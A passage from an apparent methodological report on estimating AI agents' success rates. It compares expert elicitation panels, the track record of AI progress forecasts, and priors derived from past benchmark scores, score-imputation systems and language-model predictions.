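Limited evidence suggests that discussion improves experts' estimates. In the 2011 study of life scientists, second estimates, made after a discussion, were more accurate than first ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared SHELF, the classical model and equal weighting on priors for a clinical trial. According to Hartley, SHELF outperformed the classical model in this comparison, but the dataset was too small to support a general conclusion.

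### Two panels on AI risk

AI researchers have run panels of this kind, but to estimate risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much a language model would help a cybercrime group attack a large company. They chose five exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records the fastest human team's time on each. For each of the five, they asked for the probability that the group would succeed in creating malware if that was the hardest exercise its model could solve. They also told the experts that the probability without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

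The researchers invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two of the eleven could not attend and two more left the two-hour online workshop halfway through, so seven answered every question. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misread the question.

The experts worked in two groups and followed the IDEA protocol. For each exercise they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and give a first estimate, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise. Their final estimates were:

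| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot, while Group B reasoned that real malware development is messier than isolated exercises. On the fourth exercise, discussion narrowed the spread within Group A from 20 percentage points to 5, and within Group B from 3 points to none. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25, so agreement within a group did not show that its estimate was accurate.

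Murray and colleagues then fitted a curve relating the probability of success to the fastest human time. They used Bayesian interpolation with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible curves from the posterior distribution. Exercises on which the experts disagreed more had less influence on the curve. They present the curve as an illustration of the trend, and its uncertainty is wide for the hardest exercises, mainly because the groups disagreed. The researchers conclude from the estimates that the models of the time raised the probability from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

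The five final answers for Frog WAF average 58%, which no expert gave. If they had been estimates of an agent's success rate, averaging the experts' densities would have produced a prior with as much information as about eight observations at most, even if each expert had been certain of their own estimate. Because the answers came from two conversations, they are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

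*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also used the IDEA protocol. Its experts gave a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. The researchers fitted a distribution to each answer, then used Monte Carlo simulation to sample across experts and across the steps of the attack. If every expert supplies the same number of samples for a quantity, pooling the samples is equivalent to averaging the experts' densities.

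Both panels estimated the risk that follows from a given capability rather than the capability itself, so their estimates cannot serve as priors for a success rate. Evaluators can still use the panels' procedures. An organiser who wants seven complete sets of answers may have to invite twenty people, and separate discussion groups can reveal when a consensus depends on who took part. The pilot also confirmed how much the definition matters, because some experts were unsure whether the model had to solve an exercise once or consistently. Evaluators have an advantage over the risk researchers because they can soon compare a predicted success rate with real results, while nobody can readily observe how often criminals succeed with a given model.

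### Completed evaluations as seed questions

That advantage makes the classical model practical for AI evaluation, because every finished evaluation can become a seed question. Hanea and Nane want seed questions to have the same format as the real question. They prefer questions from the same field whose answers will arrive soon after the session, such as next week's score for another model on the same pool of tasks. Finished but unpublished results are also acceptable, but public leaderboard scores would mostly test the experts' memory.

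The format matters because chance adds to the uncertainty in a score, as it did in the earlier question about counts. The first expert's 90% range for θ would contain a score on 20 tasks only about 78% of the time. The analyst should therefore use seed evaluations with many tasks or ask for a range for the score itself.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15. They base this on experience, since nobody has properly studied the point. To see how many it takes to separate skill from luck, compare a well-calibrated expert with an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The analyst accepts anyone who stays within a set number of misses:

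| Seed questions | Misses allowed | Well-calibrated expert passes | Overconfident expert passes | At least one of ten overconfident experts passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 93% | 17% | 84% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 5% | 41% |
| 35 | 6 | 94% | 0.3% | 3% |

Twenty questions are enough to judge one expert, but picking the best performer from a panel of ten takes about 35, because a larger panel makes it more likely that somebody passes by luck. Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. An expert whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time passes the 20-question test in 63% of cases, and reducing both kinds of error to 5% would take about 130 questions.

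These figures assume that the seed questions are independent, but an expert who overrates one model will probably overrate it on every benchmark. If 35 seed questions cover five models with seven evaluations each, and errors about the same model have a correlation of 0.3, the questions provide only as much information as about 12 independent ones. Collecting predictions over several months, with a few for each new model, is therefore better than collecting them all in one session.

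## How well do experts predict what AI models will score?

Hardly any evaluator has 35 scored predictions on file for each of its experts. Until evaluators collect them, the best guide to how far to trust an expert's estimate of 30% is the public record of forecasts made before the results were known. That record is short. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Most existing forecasts are of the highest score that any model will reach by a certain date, but a prior needs a prediction of how one named model will do on a test that may start next week.

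### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. About 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They forecast the best score on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, and could add a range that they were 80% sure of. The outcomes appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

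| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
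| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. Across all five, 81% of the ranges (557 of 684) contained the outcome. This is close to the 80% people claimed, and better than the 68% that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found for 80% intervals in biology.

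This is limited evidence that the forecasters were well calibrated. The 684 ranges concern only five outcomes, so one surprising result would have made more than a hundred of them miss. Fewer than 40% of the people who forecast a benchmark added a range, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the share in the last column may have been calculated before that change. Calibration was worse when the same survey asked about the combined revenue of three AI companies. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the answer, which was nearly twice the median forecast.

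Some written explanations help account for the misses. On Cybench, several people called the exercises hard without extrapolating the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores usually rise fast once they start climbing, and guessed a number near the ceiling.

A single announcement can strongly sway forecasts, as happened with FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before that news was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The review acknowledges the same overreaction by its own writer, who expected in May 2025 that the score would end the year clearly above 50%.

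In this survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. The difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39), so it doesn't give evaluators a clear reason to choose experts based on their general opinions about AI.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) runs monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its best-known miss so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best accuracy of any model would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's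 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

However, GPT-5.2's 33% was 5 problems out of 15, on the set for the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark changes its problems, so the same model may score lower on another set. According to a comment below the institute's post, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one of the 15, which made three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved only two that no other model had.

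Chance alone could produce part of such a miss. A model with a true rate of 14% has about a 5% probability of solving at least 5 of 15 problems. If four equally good models try, the probability that at least one does so rises to about 18%. The top scorer is usually both good and lucky, so forecasters have to allow for this increase when they predict the best score, but not when they predict one named model's score.

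A later LEAP survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May.

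The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that time horizons double about every seven months, which is close to the average since 2019. That forecast was sensible if the faster growth of 2025 was temporary. One model then accounted for most of the year's expected growth in under three weeks, while the survey was still open, so late respondents may have seen its result before they answered.

The institute had seen experts underestimate AI before. In its earlier study of biological risk, the typical forecaster did not expect a model to match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test before 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey. Participants in AI Digest's survey were also too cautious about biology. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI raised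 it.

Older forecasts missed by more, but they were made when few people had any experience of extrapolating benchmark scores. In 2021, forecasters in a contest set up by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57% and the best score was 68%.

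### Whether the misses share a direction

Most of the recorded misses are underestimates, but forecasters have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the end of August. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread (tdo, 2025), a commenter noted in August that the best score was 75%, and it was still below 85% at the end of the year. Another commenter read the scenario's curve as predicting that METR's 80% horizon would be four hours at the end of 2025. The actual figure was 1.5 hours the following April.

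The same forecaster can also guess too high one year and too low the next. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey and later joined METR, judged that her benchmark predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high. On 14 January 2026, when METR's longest 50% horizon was about five hours, she forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to the range from about 15 to 40 hours. She explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher to allow for a possible acceleration. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. If she had corrected her January forecast for the previous year's error, she would have lowered it.

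It is hard to say how wrong the January forecast was. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's whole range for December. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR staff said bluntly that the measurements were noisy. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is near the bottom of Cotra's range, so those tasks could not have shown how wrong the forecast was. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

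In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra also scored ten forecasts about specific AI feats. In January she had given five of them an 80% chance of happening within the year and the other five a 20% chance, so about five should happen by December if she was well calibrated. By 13 August, AI systems had clearly managed two: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had arguably managed two more, a simple visual novel and a publishable mathematics paper, but nobody had come close to having an AI organise a wedding. By this count her probabilities still look reasonable, but Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

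These reports tend to exaggerate how often experts underestimate AI, for two reasons. The first is that the LiveCodeBench forecast, the LEAP horizon forecast and both of Cotra's reviews were scored early. A model can beat a forecast of the year's best score at any time, but nobody can know that the forecast was too high until the year ends, so early scoring can only reveal underestimates.

The second is that people write about surprises. The LiveCodeBench result came first in a post that picked highlights from a long questionnaire. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several models in a row beating the writer's expectations, but without numbers recorded beforehand, readers can't check by how much. AI Digest's survey is better evidence because its organisers fixed all the questions in advance and Epoch AI reported every outcome. The errors in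 its forecasts of benchmark scores were far smaller than those in the famous misses.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts overestimate AI. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on real research work, where models handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart and the projections from it suggest, and he thinks the gap is growing. He could be right even if experts underestimate benchmark scores, because real work is messier than a benchmark. This matters for a prior when the evaluation uses messy tasks, because an expert who has learned from clean benchmarks to guess higher may then guess too high.

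### Forecasts about people using AI

In METR's well-known 2025 randomised trial, developers and outside experts overestimated how much AI tools would help. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on randomly chosen tasks. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%. Outside economists expected a 39% reduction, and outside machine-learning researchers expected 38%. The developers took 19% longer with the tools.

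The forecasters predicted a substantial speed-up, but the trial found a slowdown. Alexander Barry, a statistician who consulted on the trial, recalls that they had heard that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, the AI code editor, before. The true share was 44%, so the forecasters had underestimated the developers' experience, which does not explain why their predictions were too optimistic.

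METR has since repeated the study. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, METR found the new data too confounded to give a reliable estimate, but the developers' behaviour and interviews suggested that AI helped them more in early 2026 than a year before.

The trial measured how fast people work, so it provides little evidence about whether experts can predict a model's own score. A model can score well on benchmarks without helping its users much. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Among those with access to leading language models, 5.2% completed the core procedure, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, although such models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks.

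Experts have also guessed too low on this kind of question. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Whether error grows with lead time

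Forecasts should get worse the further ahead they look, because a mistake about the rate of progress compounds. Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons double every seven months, but they actually double every three and a half, roughly the pace that Redwood Research's post gives for 2025. After a week, the forecast is about 2% too low. After a year, the true horizon is 3.3 times the forecast. With a slope of 0.6 on METR's curve, a task that the forecaster rates at 50% would have a true success rate of less than 50.5% after a week and 67% after a year.

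Longer-range forecasts can be badly wrong. One research team extrapolated the length of task that models can solve without writing out their reasoning, and its median prediction was that this could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the figure for GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

Measuring how lead time affects accuracy would require asking the same experts the same benchmark question a year, a month and a week ahead, and nobody appears to have done this. The existing cases show no clear pattern. Hundreds of people predicted FrontierMath almost perfectly a year in advance, while Epoch AI's reviewer, forecasting seven months ahead with more data, guessed too high. The LiveCodeBench forecast covered a full year but proved wrong within weeks.

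### One named model, next week

An expert who predicts a named model's score doesn't need to guess when companies will release better models or whether they will publish the results, and the rate of progress hardly matters. The remaining uncertainty comes from how well the model can do these tasks, how well the evaluators set it up, and luck. These forecasts should be more accurate than the ones above, but there is almost no evidence on whether they are.

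In the closest case, which was informal, a blogger asked his Twitter followers to predict METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex shortly after their release in February 2026. Their answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex. METR's figure for Opus is about 12 hours, roughly 50% more than the average guess. It was the longest of any model at that point, so the followers were also wrong to expect a longer horizon for Codex. However, 7.9 hours is well inside METR's interval for Opus. The size of the error also depends on when the predictions are scored, because METR corrected its slope penalty less than two weeks after publishing the result.

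Quizzes could supply more evidence of how well experts predict model performance. In 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini published one that asks visitors how likely GPT-4 is to answer each question correctly, then scores their probabilities. The format suits the problem well because it concerns one model under known conditions and gives an answer immediately. But anyone can take a public quiz, and this one covers only single questions. An expert who judges individual questions badly may still estimate the overall rate well, because errors on separate questions can cancel.

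A model's name may not identify the version that was tested. Barry points out that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. An expert who had used the launched version and predicted METR's result would have been judging a different model. Statistical choices matter just as much for a measure like the time horizon. Barry built his own version of METR's statistical model, and its 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice METR's, mostly within the margins of error. An expert's prediction of a time horizon could therefore be off by a factor of two even if the expert had judged the AI correctly. It is fairer to ask experts to predict a plain success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

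Evaluators could build a proper record of expert predictions with little effort. METR says it needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and the model's scores on other benchmarks are often already public during that time. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added about 20 models to its page. If ten experts had written down a range before each result, there would now be about 200 predictions about named models.

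### Correcting a stated prior

Suppose the evaluators have no record for the expert in the running example, who expects a success rate of 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. They can borrow one from AI Digest's survey. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the outcome minus the median forecast was −7.1, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points. The correction takes four steps:

1. Square the errors, average them and take the square root. The typical error is 12.3 points.
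2. Use 0.123 instead of 0.10 in the conversion formula: 0.21/0.123² − 1, or about 13 equivalent observations instead of 20.
3. Keep the mean at 30%, which gives Beta(3.9, 9.1).
4. Add the results. After 13 successes in 20 tasks, the posterior mean is 16.9/33, or 51%, compared with 47.5% for the prior as stated.

The borrowed record is an imperfect match. Its forecasts were made a year ahead, so the typical error is too large for a test next week. But each forecast was the median of hundreds of answers, which is usually more accurate than a single expert's answer. Nobody knows which effect is bigger.

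A second estimate comes from disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. An analyst who questions only one expert captures only the first half. Doubling the variance to include the second gives a standard deviation of 14 points, or 9.5 equivalent observations. This estimate is also rough, because the forecasts covered many subjects besides benchmarks, but it is similar to the first.

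Shifting the mean is harder to justify. The four outcomes were on average 6.6 points above the forecasts, which might suggest raising the expert's 30% to about 37%. But with errors this scattered, the average has a standard error of 6 points, so it could easily be zero. The table shows what each choice would do:

| Treatment of the expert's prior | Prior mean | Standard deviation | Equivalent observations | Posterior mean after 13 of 20 |
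|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 30% | 10 points | 20 | 47.5% |
| Widened to the survey's typical error | 30% | 12.3 points | 13 | 51% |
| Widened for disagreement between experts | 30% | 14.1 points | 9.5 | 54% |
| Shifted by the survey's average error and widened | 36.6% | 13.5 points | 12 | 54.5% |

The last row uses 13.5 points because the shift is itself uncertain, and that uncertainty belongs in the prior.

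For an expert without a record, cutting the stated count by a third to a half and leaving the mean unchanged seems about right. The famous underestimates are weak grounds for raising every forecast, because they are a selected group and most of them concern the best model in the world rather than a particular one. An expert's own record can justify shifting the mean once it is long enough. With 20 independent predictions and errors as scattered as the survey's, the standard error of the average error falls to 2.7 points. If the results were then more than 5 or 6 points above that expert's forecasts on average, it would be reasonable to add the average difference to the expert's next forecast.

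## Can earlier results or a language model replace the human expert?

Few evaluators employ an expert with a long record of predictions, but nearly all have earlier benchmark scores and a language model. An analyst can compute a prior from the scores or ask the language model the questions a facilitator would ask a person, and either method is much cheaper than a panel of experts.

### Priors from past scores

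Ergun and colleagues entered a competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference with the method mentioned earlier, which predicts a system's success rate on a new benchmark from at most 31 revealed results. It takes the prior mean from public evaluation records:

1. For each earlier pairing of a system with a benchmark, with S successes and F failures, compute the rate (S + ½)/(S + F + 1).
2. Average these rates for the model in question, giving every benchmark the same total weight, so that one huge table of results cannot dominate.
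3. If the records don't cover the model on at least two families of benchmarks, use the average over all models instead, which is 50.7%.
4. Treat the resulting mean, m, as worth two observations, which gives the prior Beta(2m, 2(1−m)).

The records contain 17.7 million responses, but the prior they produce is very weak. Ergun and colleagues fixed its count at 2 so that the old scores would supply a starting point that new results would quickly replace. They chose 2 by trying several values during development rather than estimating it from the data. After 31 results, the prior's weight is 2/33, or 6%. In the running example, an agent without any record would get a posterior mean of 63.7% after 13 successes in 20 tasks, compared with 63.6% from the flat prior.

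They tested the method on 79 system–benchmark pairs. For each pair, half the items supplied the revealed results and the other half tested the predictions, and they repeated this with eight random splits. When they computed the prior for a benchmark, they left out all the records from its family. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their area score averages the Brier scores after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 results, with half weight for the first and last. To find out how much the prior mattered, they replayed the same results with different means and counts:

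| Prior mean | Equivalent observations | Area score | Brier score after 31 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from past scores | 0.5 | 0.2082 | 0.1744 |
| Learned from past scores | 1 | 0.2024 | 0.1743 |
| Learned from past scores | 2 | 0.2003 | 0.1742 |
| Learned from past scores | 8 | 0.2094 | 0.1759 |
| Learned from past scores | 32 | 0.2288 | 0.1919 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2420 | 0.1751 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.2173 | 0.1746 |
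| 50% | 2 | 0.1996 | 0.1742 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.2111 | 0.1742 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.2320 | 0.1744 |

Counts of 8 and 32 did worse than a count of 2, and the learned mean did slightly worse than using 50% for everybody. At first sight, this is evidence against giving an expert's prior a weight of 20 tasks.

The scores show why such a low count worked best. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is the sum of the randomness of individual outcomes and the squared distance between 50% and the true success rate. After 31 results, only the randomness and a small estimation error remain in the score of 0.174, so the randomness is about 0.169. That leaves 0.081 for the squared distance, so the true rates were typically about 28 points from 50%. The conversion formula turns an error of that size into 0.25/0.081 − 1, or 2.1 equivalent observations. The same calculation gives a typical error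 of 29 points for the learned mean.

So a count of 2 was right for a prediction that misses by 29 points. An expert who typically misses by 12 points, as the forecasters in AI Digest's survey did, would justify a count of about 13. With 20 tasks and a true rate near 30%, using that expert's prediction instead of a flat prior would reduce the typical error of the final estimate from about 9 points to just under 8. In the replay, a count of 32 overstated the prior's accuracy so much that the learned mean was still making the estimates worse after 31 results.

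The learned mean also had little chance to do well. For 46 of the 79 pairs, the records did not cover the model well enough, so the method used the overall average, which is close to 50% anyway. For the other 33, it averaged the model's scores on whatever benchmarks the records contained, regardless of difficulty. On some of those benchmarks, a "success" is a successful attack on the model, so a high score is a bad sign. The method never uses the content of the new benchmark, whereas an expert would start by looking at the tasks. Ergun and colleagues also tuned their method on these same 79 pairs, so the best count might be a little different on new pairs.

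A similar model's record on the same tasks is closer to what the expert knows. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) used such records to choose mathematics problems for training. In this training, a model writes eight answers to each problem and learns from the differences between right and wrong ones, so it learns nothing when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. They had a smaller model answer each of 250 problems 16 times, and turned its success rate on each problem into a Beta prior for the larger model. They counted the 16 answers as only about 4 observations, because a different model had written them.

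In 16 training runs per method, these priors reduced the share of useless problems during the first ten steps by 55% compared with a flat prior, although the trained models' final accuracy was about the same. The experiment tested the priors on selecting problems, which requires less precision than estimating a success rate. Sha and colleagues point out that a ranking from easy to hard may not be enough even for selection if the models' overall success rates differ. Evaluators will usually face that difference, because developers release new models when they outperform the old ones.

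If the agent's predecessor solved 6 of the same 20 tasks, an analyst who gave those results the same quarter weight would use a Beta(1.5, 3.5) prior. If the agent then solved 13 of the 20 tasks, the posterior mean would be 58%.

### Filling in missing scores

Predictions can be much more accurate when the new model already has scores on other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, finding 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23%). Among models that share the same benchmarks, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores, so two numbers per model account for most of the pattern.

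Their system, BenchPress, fits a model of roughly this form on the logit scale:

logit(score) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Each AI model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. The computer holds the benchmark numbers fixed while it finds the best model numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. It can then multiply these numbers to predict the score in any empty cell. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores, half the predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score. With scores from five well-chosen benchmarks, half were within 3.9 points.

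The test most like a real evaluation covered 27 newly released models. For each model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the system only to data from before its release, then supplied five of its scores. The median prediction error was 4.8 points. That is close to the noise in the data, since changing the test software can shift a benchmark score by more than 5 points, and the collection mixes developers' own figures with independent ones. The system predicts published scores, which may differ from those a careful evaluator would measure.

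BenchPress cannot predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, because the system needs those scores to estimate v₁ and v₂. Evaluators with a new set of 20 tasks would first have to test earlier models on it. Testing eight models once on each task would cost $48,000 at $300 an attempt. Each score would also have a chance error of about 10 points, which would make the predictions much less accurate than the published figure. The method therefore suits an organisation that runs the same private tasks on every new model, but it offers little when a task set is new.

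### Predicting from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had language models predict scores on benchmarks they knew only from a written description. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, the data and the test conditions, without the benchmark's name or any scores. Other language models then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

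GPT-5's predictions missed by 14.8 points on average for results published in 2025, compared with 19.6 for a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, and 23.0 for always guessing the average score. A second test, meant to rule out that GPT-5 had seen the answers in training, used 79 results from papers that had just come out. The average error was almost the same, at 15.0 points, and with web search it was 14.1.

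A language model that can search may find the answer instead of predicting it. Park and colleagues first let GPT-5 use its built-in search, but an audit showed that it could identify about 70% of the papers that contained the results, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers. An analyst who asks a language model about a public benchmark needs a similar precaution.

Seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning also tried the task, making 20 predictions each. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same questions. The pilot was small, and the students had less information than an expert in a proper elicitation, who would see sample tasks and earlier models' scores.

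The researchers examined GPT-5's 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy scores. In about a third of them, its prediction was too close to the score expected from random guessing, and in another third it underestimated how mistakes compound over several steps of reasoning. The second weakness is especially concerning for agents. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. A predictor that ignores this compounding would guess far too high.

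GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder, and its accuracy rose as the real gap between them grew. An analyst could use such comparisons to order tasks by difficulty in a hierarchical model, even if the predicted scores were too rough to use as the prior mean.

To compare these sources with an expert, suppose that each one predicts 30% for the agent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the published error sizes convert into equivalent observations as follows:

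| Source of the prediction | Published or derived error | Standard deviation | Equivalent observations | Posterior mean after 13 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past scores (Ergun and colleagues) | Typical error of 29 points | 29 points | 1.5 | 63% |
| PhD students, from a description (Park and colleagues) | Average error of 19.6 points | 25 points | 2.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5, from a description (Park and colleagues) | Average error of 14.8 points | 19 points | 5 | 58% |
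| BenchPress, five other scores known (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | Median error of 4.8 points | 7 points | 40 | 42% |

The last row is probably too generous. A median doesn't show how large the worst errors are, and real errors tend to include more large ones than a bell curve would. BenchPress also gives a 90% range for each prediction, and converting that range into a prior would be safer than relying on its average accuracy. The row for GPT-5 comes from tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mostly on ordinary question sets, so nobody knows whether it holds for an agent released this year.

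### Asking a language model for a prior

In the studies described so far, researchers asked for a single number and measured its error afterwards. Other researchers have asked language models for the whole prior, including its width, but nearly always on subjects other than AI.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, used a language model to produce priors for medical prediction models. These models multiply each measurement, such as blood pressure, by a coefficient that represents how strongly it affects the outcome. The researchers asked the language model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient, using 100 rewordings of the same request. They averaged the 100 resulting bell curves into one prior, much as an analyst averages experts' densities.

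Capstick and colleagues compared the result with a standard uninformative prior on one artificial dataset and five medical ones. One of the medical datasets was private, so the language models could not have seen it in training. It contained 371 days of home-sensor data from 78 people living with dementia, with labels for whether the person had a urinary tract infection. Labels were scarce because each one required a urine sample and a health professional. With the language model's priors, the prediction model reached its best accuracy after about 15 labels. By their estimate, this was more than six months earlier in the study than with the uninformative prior.

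The usefulness of such priors depends heavily on which language model supplies them. Selby and colleagues asked several models for Beta priors on 25 proportions from fields such as healthcare and marketing. A human expert's number of equivalent observations ought to reflect how much is known about the question, but the language models' numbers varied more between models than between questions. GPT models gave consistently strong priors, Llama models gave weaker ones, and Mistral 7B occasionally set the Beta parameter *a* to 1,000 or more. With a mean of 30%, such a prior is equivalent to at least 3,333 observations, and 13 successes in 20 would move the estimate only to 30.2%.

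Selby and colleagues also repeated a published exercise in which six psychologists gave priors for typical correlations in their fields. The language models' priors had little in common with the psychologists', and telling a model to act as a specialist in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference. In a test on December weather in 25 cities, many of the language models' priors predicted worse than a simple model fitted to a couple of real observations. The language models in these tests are several generations old. Newer ones give better estimates, but their stated uncertainty is still a problem.

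### The width of the answer

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, asked GPT-4o to predict the correlation, with a standard deviation, for each of 2,096 pairs of variables. It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 pairs, or 74%. The researchers traced this to a misreading of the question. The standard deviation was meant to describe GPT-4o's uncertainty about the correlation, but GPT-4o treated it as the variation between random samples and assumed a sample size of 100, for which the usual formula gives 1/√100, or 0.1. Its 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 49% of the time.

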